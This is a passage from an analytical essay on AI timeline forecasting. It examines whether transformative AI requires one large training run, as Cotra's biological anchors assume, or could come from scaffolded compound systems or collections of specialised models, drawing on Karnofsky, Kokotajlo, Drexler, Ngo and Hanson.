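Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either, but he thought something "not too far off" was a strong contender. He also thought that enough computation for this very crude method, plus decades to improve it and build environments, did give a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky had called the assumption "tentative" and probably false, while Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version was probably true, though also tentative. They disagreed about whether methods descended from those of 2020 would keep improving with more computation.

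In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, argued that computation deserved most of the attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy objected that some old algorithms could never match new ones on any hardware. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, and that researchers find a new algorithm with a larger range when extra computation stops helping the old one.

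Kosoy pointed out that Xu's view supports only some of the anchors. If researchers always find something close to the best algorithm for the computation they have, they should match the brain once they have as much computation as biology used. But the neural network anchors estimate the computation needed to train a brain-sized network with 2020 methods. Those methods might stop improving long before then, and their replacements might need quite different amounts of computation.

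Paul Christiano's chess comparison in the same discussion shows both effects. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship while spending about 50 times less on computation. Modern hardware would have cut that spending by far more than a thousandfold. For reaching the 2015 level of play, software mattered more, because the old programs basically couldn't get there on any amount of hardware. If AI is like chess, Kosoy is right that scaling up today's method gives no bound, and Karnofsky's argument depends on the decades of new ideas that he included.

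### What the 2026 retrospective found

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast's inputs with what happened over the next five years, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's later version. Both forecasters had expected effective computation, the amount a developer can use multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. A gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years to close at the expected rate and just under ten at the actual rate.

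Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, though she didn't account for developers also making their training runs longer. Her estimate of algorithmic progress, the main source of the error, relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers couldn't directly measure their progress towards a transformative model. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of easy improvements remain, than on tasks that researchers have already worked on extensively.

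When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander doesn't list the single-model assumption among the failures. That omission is little evidence for the assumption, because he was checking measured inputs, and nobody can observe which route reaches AGI first until one does. The 2030 date shows that a forecaster can get a short timeline while keeping the assumption.

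The correction supports one of Karnofsky's bounds but not the other. Faster growth makes it safer to say that 2060 would be surprisingly late. But he had also found it hard to sympathise with anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, and a median of 2030 implies such a chance. A simplification that errs on the late side can support an upper bound, but it can't rule out an earlier date.

Alexander is also fairly relaxed about the strangest anchors. He says the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one would barely change the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that an economist who gave a 10% chance each to the second coming and to an alien landing wouldn't restore anyone's confidence by saying they cancelled out. The objection is stronger against a central estimate than against a bound, because an absurdly generous figure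 can be a good upper limit but still shifts the centre of a weighted average. Karnofsky had already accepted that people might reject evolution's computation as a median, while insisting that it had some relevance.

The dispute over test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer, is more relevant to the single-model assumption. Alexander sees a jump in the length of tasks AI could do around 2024, when developers began using much more test-time compute. He thinks the effect was too small to matter much in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* calls this shift exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The post estimates that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

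A commenter under the same post agrees that this gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but doubts that it can continue, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Both sides could be right about the size of the gain. At 10.7-fold a year, two years is about two orders of magnitude, which is small compared with twelve but large to someone expecting AGI in 2030. Each system still used one trained model, which developers had trained further to make good use of the extra time. But Cotra's formula covers only training, so it left out the computation those models used to work out their answers.

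## The view that a system can be transformative when its model alone is not

A language model only produces text, so people who want it to do much work have to build a scaffold around it. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls the result a compound AI system, made of models, tools and ordinary algorithms that decide which part handles each input. If capability belongs to the system, a forecaster should ask what the whole system can do, and the model inside it may fall well short of Cotra's transformative model.

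Human history is the best argument for this view. Human brains have barely changed in tens of thousands of years, but the industrial revolution began only a few centuries ago. People made it possible by accumulating tools, written records, specialised trades and ways of catching mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out that making an iPhone depends on the work of about a billion people. Presumably none of them could make one alone. If organisation did so much for people, it could do a lot for models too. But everyone involved already had a human brain, so the comparison doesn't show how weak the individual models could be.

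Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues for this view as it applies to language models. Chang thinks a model holds a vast store of patterns but has no dependable way to choose among them. A separate layer would have to select the patterns a task needs, test whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of earlier conclusions and decide when to stop.

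In one of Chang's experiments, the prompt contained two sums in which the minus sign meant plus (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7). Every leading model tested answered 11 to 8 − 3. A few words of context can evidently change what a fixed model does. But the models could already add, so the experiment doesn't show that a coordination layer could supply an ability they lacked. Chang also regards the large model as necessary, but doesn't estimate how large it has to be.

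### What each part of a scaffold adds

Without tools, a model can use only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews Toolformer, an early attempt to overcome this limit. Toolformer's developers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other programs. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of arithmetic, facts and dates.

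Tools also let a system act, which a language model alone cannot do, however long it is trained. In another of their examples, several copies of GPT-4 searched the web, read the documentation for a laboratory robot and wrote the code that made the robot synthesise chemicals.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so information carries over from one call to the next only if the scaffold saves it in external memory and puts it back into the prompt. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each new skill and stores it in a library, and its programs for complicated actions call the simpler ones. The system gets better at the game without any change to the model's parameters. This is a crude substitute for the on-the-job learning that led Cotra to expect long training horizons.

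Splitting a task helps because a model's answers become less reliable as its input grows, and in a long task everything it has already written becomes part of the input. A scaffold can divide the work and give each call to the model only the input it needs. In a system called Parsel, one model describes the functions a program needs, a second model writes several versions of each, and ordinary software tests combinations of them. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in a programming benchmark on which two earlier systems had each solved at most 14.5%.

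A model working in a single pass also can't take back a mistake, so whatever it writes next builds on that mistake. A scaffold can check each result and prompt the model to try again, as a coding agent does when a test fails. This is easiest when checking the work is much easier than doing it. Whether a model can check work it couldn't do itself is a main point of dispute with people who think the base model sets the limit.

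The last mechanism is search. A model's first answer often isn't the best it can give, so the scaffold collects many answers and picks one. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, did better with a million attempts per problem than a 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand, although the larger one had taken about 100 times as much computation to train. An agent can also search in stages. In the Tree of Thoughts method, the model proposes several next steps and rates them, and the scaffold continues from the most promising. This can use over a hundred times as much computation as writing out one solution.

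Cotra's forecast probably already included some of these benefits. Her virtual worker had to do remote jobs as well as a person, and people do those jobs with a browser, files and colleagues who check their work. Giving a model the same help only makes the comparison fair. A scaffold reduces the training needed below Cotra's estimate only if it makes up for something that a brain has and the model lacks, such as memory of last week's work.

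### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and a task has 100 steps that must all be right. The model completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose a checker catches nine in ten of the model's errors, and the model always gets a step right on the second try. One step in a thousand then goes wrong, so the system completes the task with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%.

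The model itself is unchanged. To do as well without the checker, it would have to make a tenth as many mistakes. With the checker, the system can also handle longer tasks, finishing 1,000 steps as often as the model alone finished 100. It repeats less than one step per 100-step task on average, so nearly all the extra cost comes from checking. If a check costs as much as a step, the system costs about twice as much to run as the model alone.

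The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that one uncaught mistake ruins the task, and that the checker never rejects good work, though false alarms would mostly waste time. A more important assumption is that every retry succeeds. A model often fails a step because the step is hard for it, and a second attempt is then more likely to fail than the first was. If half the retries fail, 0.55% of steps go wrong and the chance of finishing the task drops to 58%. If the model can never do the steps it got wrong, the chance falls back to 37%.

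Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at Cognizant AI Lab, tried a more elaborate version on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests they cite, the leading models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

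Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call for each move. It keeps asking for that move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability:

**p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)**

If a model gets 99% of moves right, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, so the system would solve the 20-disk puzzle about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that to 99% and takes about four calls per move. MAKER completed the million moves without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models were good enough.

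Voting doesn't require a separate checker, but it works only when the right answer is the most common one. If the model usually makes the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more certain to win. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding badly formatted answers, because formatting errors often accompany reasoning errors.

The puzzle also comes divided into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division by itself. They acknowledge that a short program would also solve the puzzle. The result is good evidence that a scaffold can make a model carry out known steps far more reliably. It is much weaker evidence about scientific research, where a large part of the work is finding out what the steps are.

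### Kokotajlo's bureaucracies

Some forecasters were already thinking about such systems in 2021, when they barely worked. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) in 2016, and asked what developers could have built by the end of 2020. With that speedup, a project the size of AlphaStar could have used 1e35 FLOP, roughly the amount that Cotra gave even odds of being enough for a transformative model.

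One of the five answers was an amplified language model. Developers would first use about 1e34 FLOP to train GPT-7, a hypothetical successor to GPT-3 that would have 1e17 parameters. People would then write a library of prompts that work like functions in a program. One might extract the factual claims from a paragraph, another turn each claim into a search query, and a third compare the claim with the results. Together these would make a fact-checker, which an article-writing function could call. Kokotajlo called this kind of arrangement a bureaucracy. The largest would run continuously, storing notes for later use and revising its own plans.

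The rest of the budget would go to evolving bureaucracies. Developers would run 50,000 different ones for 100 million calls each, keep the best, make variations on them and repeat this for 50,000 generations. At the post's six FLOP per parameter, this comes to about 1.5e35 FLOP, but only if each call processes a single token (a word or part of a word). A call that reads a page would use hundreds of times more compute, so the budget would allow far less evolution than the post suggests.

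Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one of the five projects would lead to transformative AI. He reckoned that anyone who gave it 80%, instead of Cotra's 50%, should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. He offered the projects as intuition pumps, and the post contains no evidence of how a bureaucracy's ability grows with the number of calls.

The amplified model is also closer to Cotra's method than it seems. Training GPT-7 alone takes about a third of the computation in her median estimate for the medium-horizon network, and running and evolving the bureaucracies draws on the same total. A forecaster could keep both of Cotra's curves and let the required computation cover a system as well as a network.

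In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years that relies much more on bureaucracies. In 2022, developers dream of an assistant that takes a request such as "Buy me a USB stick" and passes it to a smaller bureaucracy for shopping, but these products aren't very useful. In 2024 they still lose track of what they are doing. They improve in 2025, when developers start to train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. By then it is more fashionable to make models run for longer than to make them bigger, and in 2026 AI assistants start to do valuable work.

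Much of this happened. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said that bureaucracies were basically what people now call agent frameworks. He had wrongly expected the training to involve games such as Diplomacy. Developers used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He had also predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, but some developers did.

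*What 2026 looks like* only partly supports the system view, because its bureaucracies perform disappointingly for years. Its 2026 assistants succeed after developers have trained the models to work inside such systems, and the story adds that "it just took bigger and more advanced models". If a scaffold works only with a model trained to use it, their joint results can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

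### Measuring an improvement in training computation

To compare a scaffold with a larger training run, a forecaster needs a common unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a plain model would need to match an improved one. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C.
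2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the computation C′ with which a model could reach that higher performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with five times the computation, the browser's gain is 5. In the terms of Cotra's forecast, a gain of 10 that applied to everything a transformative model had to do would lower the training computation required by one order of magnitude.

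Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running new experiments. They mostly looked for cases where a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer took about 1.5e22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1e23, so the gain was more than 20-fold on the tests that Toolformer won.

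| Improvement | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calls a calculator, a search engine and other programs | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Text retrieval | Looks up similar passages in a database | 43 on one dataset; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
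| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step before answering | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Verification | Picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS agent | Tests its own code and searches a tree of attempts | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 times |
| InstructGPT | Learns from human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

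Most of the improvements in the review had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. The review covers anything developers do to a model after its initial training, so it includes InstructGPT, which has no scaffold. All of these methods can improve a product without another enormous training run, which matters for a forecast based on the cost of such runs.

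The individual figures are rough. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks where their method looks best, and many of the larger models had too little training data for their size, which made them easier to beat. A high gain can also mean that more training barely helps on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from the results of Minerva, a model trained further on scientific papers, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. They thought some of their Minerva estimates were implausibly high.

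The gains were also narrower than those from a larger training run, which tends to improve almost everything. A calculator, for example, improves arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each further improvement to the same task would add less, so a forecaster can't multiply the figures together. They also found that chain of thought usually helped large models more than small ones, so part of its benefit depended on the training run it was supposed to replace.

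For many agents, the measure doesn't work. If no bare model can synthesise a chemical or play Minecraft, then no amount of extra training computation matches the agent, and the gain is undefined. These agents are the clearest cases of a system doing what its model can't, but forecasters can't get a number from them to use in the calculation.

The review reflects the state of the field in 2023, and most of its figures come from models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers have since trained several of the techniques into the models. Current reasoning models, for example, work step by step without a special prompt, so much of the gain from chain of thought now comes from the base model rather than the scaffold. Estimating how much a scaffold adds to a current model requires new measurements.

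### A formal argument against the single model

In May 2026, Liao, Li and colleagues tried to prove that systems have an advantage that scaling can't remove. Their paper, *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, starts from a problem they call the Average Trap. Training adjusts one set of parameters to do well on average across many tasks. If each task has different ideal parameters, the resulting compromise is ideal for none of them.

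For a model with a single parameter θ, the extra error is approximately:

**Σ (α_k / 2) × H_k × (θ − θ_k)²**

Here α_k is the share of the training that concerns task k, θ_k is the ideal parameter for that task, and H_k measures how quickly performance worsens as θ moves away from θ_k. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, with errors θ² and (θ − 2)². Two specialist models, one with θ = 0 and the other with θ = 2, would each have no error on their own task. A single model for both tasks has the lowest average error at θ = 1, where its error on each task is 1.

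The second part of the argument is that a system of specialists needs less data than a single model. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is roughly the number of things that can vary independently. Liao and colleagues assume that each real task has few dimensions, while all the tasks together have many. A single model needs about ε^(−D) examples to reduce its error to ε, where D is the total number of dimensions. A system of K specialists, each with a task of at most d dimensions, needs about (K/ε)^d. In an invented example with 20 dimensions in total, ten specialists with five dimensions each and a target error of 0.1, the single model needs 10^20 examples and the system needs 10^10.

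The system also has to send each question to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues show that routing errors increase with the number of specialists, and conclude that beyond some best number, adding more does harm. But both terms in their bound grow with the number of specialists if d stays fixed. The best number can be above one only if d falls as developers divide the work more finely, and the bound doesn't include that decrease.

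Liao and colleagues then extend the argument to agents that pass work to one another, weighting each agent's mistakes by their effect on the final output. If every agent doubles the error it receives, a mistake by the first of ten agents is 512 times as large by the end. They therefore recommend putting checks or votes after long chains and before important decisions, so that errors shrink along the way. This advice fits the arithmetic of the hundred-step task.

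The system's exponential advantage depends mostly on its being given information that the single model is not. Liao and colleagues assume that real tasks have a simple structure, and they give the system specialists that match it and a router that almost always chooses correctly. They assume the single model learns as if the tasks had no such structure. But a large network can learn to identify the kind of task from its input and use different parts of itself for different tasks.

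The Average Trap has a similar weakness. In the toy example, a second parameter would let one model do both tasks perfectly. When Liao and colleagues compare how much data each side needs, they assume a network large enough to fit every training example, so it doesn't have to compromise on any of them.

For their best case, they also assume that tasks have almost nothing in common. Real tasks share a lot. For example, reading carefully helps with both law and chemistry. Liao and colleagues calculate that the advantage shrinks steadily as the overlap between tasks grows and disappears when they overlap completely. If learning one task makes another easier, a single model may even do better, a possibility their formula leaves out.

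Their definition gives every agent its own parameters, but in many agent systems every agent calls the same model. That model's parameters have to serve every task, so if the Average Trap exists, it affects the system too. Prompting one copy to act as a lawyer and another as a chemist changes only their inputs. At most, the proof supports using separately trained specialists. It gives no reason to expect a scaffold around one general model to outperform that model.

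*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when several agents share one base model, a single agent can reproduce their work by switching between their prompts and tools while keeping one shared history. Given the same context and settings at each step, both setups produce the same possible transcripts with the same probabilities. The single agent often needs less compute because it can reuse earlier computation. But it still makes all the same calls, so the proof is an argument against using several agents, not against using a scaffold.

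Combining several outputs of one model can still produce something that no single output would. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) proves that this requires at least one of three effects. In feasibility expansion, the combination is something no copy of the model could produce. In support expansion, the combination has more kinds of content than the separate outputs. In binding set contraction, each output is at the limit of what the model can produce, and the combination is strictly within that limit. Without at least one of these effects, combining outputs adds nothing, even when people write their prompts badly.

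Suppose someone wants a reading list and the model always invents a few of the references. Keeping only the references that appear on two separate lists could produce a list with fewer invented references than any single copy of the model can write, which would be feasibility expansion. Merging lists on different topics would be support expansion. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan produced all three effects on a toy version of this task with GPT-5.4 and two smaller models. Feasibility expansion matters most to a forecast because the other two effects mainly make up for the difficulty of specifying the desired output in a prompt. A better prompt, or a model that followed instructions more closely, might do the same.

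## The view that many specialised models will do it together

The Industrial Revolution came from many technologies rather than a single machine. Spinning machines, steam engines, cheaper iron and canals each changed part of the British economy, and many of them made the others more useful. Steam pumps drained coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. Someone in 1750 who tried to predict the revolution by estimating when anybody could afford one machine that did everything would have based the forecast on a machine that nobody ever built.

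According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thought transformative AI might be more likely to come from an ecosystem of interacting projects than from one giant training run. None of these projects would have to train a brain-sized model.

The comparison doesn't show how much the projects have in common, though. The steam engine was itself fairly general, and engineers adapted the same basic design to mines, mills, ships and railways. AI could similarly become thousands of products that all depend on one very expensive model. In that case, a forecaster who estimates the cost of one large training run may still get the date right.

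### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the most detailed version of this view while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and objected to the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that keeps rewriting itself until it can outthink everybody. In a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS has the same role as "general" in AGI.

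His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of many different tasks, such as designing chips, choosing network architectures and building benchmarks.
2. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate these too, because any part of AI research that people still do is a human task.
3. AI development then speeds up without any system having to modify itself. Stable systems build other stable systems.
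4. One of the services in the collection is developing new services. A collection that can do this can eventually take on any task, so it has general intelligence even if none of its members does.
5. A single agent with all those abilities would offer customers little extra, because no particular job needs all of them.

When Drexler wrote this, researchers already had software that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, but people still had to define what it searched through. He expected people to supply the more basic ideas for some time. Automating even the routine parts, though, would let them test those ideas much faster.

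The collection also needs a way to send each task to the right service. Neural networks often represent things as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar things lie close together. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services this way, so that each request would go to the nearest service. Alibaba already used this approach to recommend products, with an algorithm that could pick 100 near neighbours from over ten million points in milliseconds. If no service was near enough, the request would go to a system that trains new models. If that failed, it would go to a broader, slower and more expensive AI research service.

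Drexler based his case for training the systems separately on how people learn. A company can have one employee who knows organic chemistry, another who knows finance and a third who looks after customers. They can all learn at the same time because little of what one learns would help the others. Someone has to coordinate them, but Drexler thought a coordinator would need only a small part of what each specialist knows.

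The specialised systems of the time took little compute to train. Drexler estimated about 1e19 FLOP for image or speech recognition and 1e21 FLOP for translation. A $150,000 computer from 2017 could do the first in hours and the second in weeks. Cotra's median for the short-horizon network, 1e31 FLOP, is ten billion times the translation figure. But planning a research programme is a very different task from recognising speech, and Drexler didn't estimate how much compute a specialised system for it would need.

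One of his examples of specialisation, a mixture-of-experts network for translation, fits the single-model assumption quite well. Its thousands of parts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning the specialties. This division of labour arose inside one model during one training run.

A narrow service can also need a large model. Drexler's ideal translator would learn from as much text as possible and would know a good deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, which all help with translation. It does one job, but training it could take as much computation as training a general assistant. Drexler was arguing against self-modifying agents and did not particularly object to large training runs. A forecaster could accept all five of his steps and still think some services need a brain-sized model.

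### Would one integrated agent do better?

The usual reply to Drexler is that a general agent would outcompete a collection of services. Part of the case comes from Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on whether people could safely limit AI systems to giving advice. Branwen thinks competition would push people towards systems that act by themselves. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. An agent can also become more capable by choosing its own actions, for example by asking for the data it would learn most from or spending longer on hard problems.

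This is an argument for autonomy, but an autonomous system can contain many models. A trading agent could use one model to read the news, another to predict prices and a third to place orders, each trained by a different company. Drexler also counted agents among the services.

However, Branwen's arithmetic sets a demanding standard for a collection of specialists. Cotra's automated scientist had to make research far more than ten times faster. If people still do the steps that take up 10% of a project's time, the project can't become more than ten times faster, no matter how fast the AI systems are. Adding people helps only if they can do those steps in parallel. Specialists could automate most of a scientist's work and still fall well short of Cotra's standard.

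Branwen also quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought that writing special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy would be infeasible, and that the jobs would change before anyone finished. Drexler's answer is the service that develops new services. Bostrom would probably have replied that software able to learn any new job already has general intelligence. They may disagree more about whether such a system has to be a single agent than about what it can do.

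Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, is a more direct reply. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that many complex tasks could be split up. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the post.

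He accepted that an AI system might have parts, but he objected to people deciding what each part does and how the parts communicate, because networks that learned their own internal structure were already beating systems that people had designed. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, building them once would be more efficient. It would be better still if the resulting system could pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

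The disagreement matters most for the coordinator. Ngo thought that combining services to do unfamiliar work would require a broad understanding of the world, while Drexler thought that this job could also be divided. If Ngo is right, the coordinator might need nearly as much training as the transformative model in Cotra's forecast, and reducing the training needed for everything else would hardly change the date. A chemical company's managers can know little chemistry, but they still rely on general human intelligence to coordinate the work. Neither Ngo nor Drexler had evidence about how capable a coordinator has to be.

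Ngo nevertheless agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, and this matters more for the forecast than their disagreement. He suggested, for example, that a model might learn to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do, and that similar changes in other professions could transform society. He claimed that unified agents would overtake the services eventually.

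Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, largely agreed. He expected services to come first because structured systems tend to be available sooner and "to work with less compute", and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. This is a serious objection if the question is which kind of AI will eventually dominate. But the arrival date of transformative AI depends on the quickest route to it, so a forecaster can accept everything Ngo and Shah said about unified agents and still expect services to bring about the transformation earlier.

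### Hanson's lumps

Shah's comment appears in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), in which the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two kinds of lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes mostly from a few big advances instead of many small ones. Tasks are lumpy if a system has to do many of them together to do any of them efficiently. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely very lumpy, and he read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks.

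Hanson compares the critics' view with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few enormous firms. Firms tend to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions, or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest from others. Most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks people similarly overestimate how easy it is to build large, unstructured software systems.

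The analogy is helpful, but models differ greatly from employees because they can be copied. Firms divide up work partly because nobody has time to learn every trade. A company that trains a model in every trade pays for the training once and can then use it in thousands of copies, so putting many skills into one system is less wasteful than teaching them all to one person. But a larger model usually costs more each time it runs, so there is still a reason to use small ones for simple work.

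In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. He also thought AI progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough, with gains concentrated in a few large advances, for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. A century now looks far too long, but progress could be fast without being lumpy, so the error in his timeline doesn't settle whether he was right about lumpiness.

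The main evidence for one general model, rather than many specialised ones, came from language models. *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2. Over the next few years, it became normal to train one large model (a foundation model) on very varied data and then adapt it to particular jobs with a little more training (fine-tuning).

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) uses invented prices to explain why this matters. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable task and automate the others as they could afford to, so automation would spread slowly. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but the next 99 would cost only $99 billion in total. The post describes this as one big innovation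 "lump", the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

In this example, the first task becomes affordable at the same time either way, and only the timing of the others changes. In practice, the lump could also be spread over several years, since models become more general gradually. The post's guess is that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything takes between five and ten orders of magnitude more training computation. If better algorithms count towards that total, growth of 10.7-fold a year (the rate in Alexander's retrospective) would produce that increase in about five to ten years.

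Drexler accepted much of this in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He said this also weakened his argument that one general system would be needlessly complicated, "significantly (but not decisively)". He still thought that generality "facilitates specialization" and that practical products supported the services picture, because developers were fine-tuning models for particular jobs and connecting different models and tools.

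### Three meanings of "many models"

By 2023, "many specialised models" could describe an industry in which nearly all the models came from a few large training runs. People who expect many models to do the work together may be making any of three claims, each affecting the forecast differently.

| Claim | How the models differ | Largest training run | Does the single-run assumption survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
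| Separately trained specialists | Each has its own parameters, learned from scratch. | The run for the most demanding specialist | Not if every specialist needs much less computation than a transformative model |
| Specialists tuned from one shared model | Each starts with the same parameters, which further training adjusts. | The run for the shared model | Mostly, though the shared model may be smaller |
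| Copies of one model in different roles | Only their prompts, tools and memories differ. | The run for that model | Yes, though the system may get more out of the model |

Separately trained specialists are the only clear break with the assumption. If C₁ to C_K are the amounts of computation needed to train K specialists, the largest single run is:

**max(C₁, C₂, …, C_K)**

This is small only if every one of them is small. If the economy can't be transformed without a specialist in, say, long research projects, and training that specialist takes 1e34 FLOP, it makes little difference to the date that the other specialists take 1e24 each. The coordinator belongs in the list too. (The total cost of all the runs is a separate matter.)

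Tuned specialists still require a shared model to be trained first, though tuning might reduce the compute needed to train it. Cotra's long horizons raise the training requirement because the main run has to include so much slow feedback. If short further runs could teach each specialist the slow parts of its own job, the main run could leave them out. That would be a good reason to expect transformative AI earlier, but a forecaster could account for it by lowering the training requirement for one model, without estimating the compute for an ecosystem of models.

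When a system uses copies of one model in different roles, any advantage over a single call to that model comes from the scaffold, as it did when MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi. Such a system might need a less capable model than Cotra imagined, but it still depends on one training run.

It can be hard to tell from a finished product whether a specialist model was developed independently or depends on a larger one. A developer might train a small legal model from scratch on millions of answers generated by a large general model. The small model would look like a separately trained specialist because it has its own parameters and training run, but nobody could have made it that way without the large model. A useful test is whether the specialist could have existed if the largest run had never happened. A network that learns to predict the shapes of proteins from laboratory measurements would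 pass this test, but many small language models might not.

### Patchwork AGI

A newer version of the view comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can do any task people can routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is AGI on its own. The agents have complementary skills, and each passes on work that another can do better or more cheaply. They describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, which can arise without anyone setting out to build it.

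In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial analysis. It asks a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to run code that looks for trends. The first agent then writes the report. Together, the agents can complete a task that none of them could do alone.

The four agents differ perhaps only in which tools they can use and how their developers set them up. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code might write the same report. The example shows that connecting agents helps when each lacks something, but not that the work needs several different models. Tomašev and colleagues also allow the agents to be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Patchwork AGI is therefore compatible with all three claims in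 the table.

Proponents of this view give an economic reason to expect a variety of models. The most capable model costs too much to use for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers supply cheap models for particular needs. This argument is persuasive for routine work, which a small model can do, but less so for the hardest tasks in science and engineering, where there may be no cheaper model that is good enough. If those tasks determine when transformative AI arrives, the best model available still matters most.

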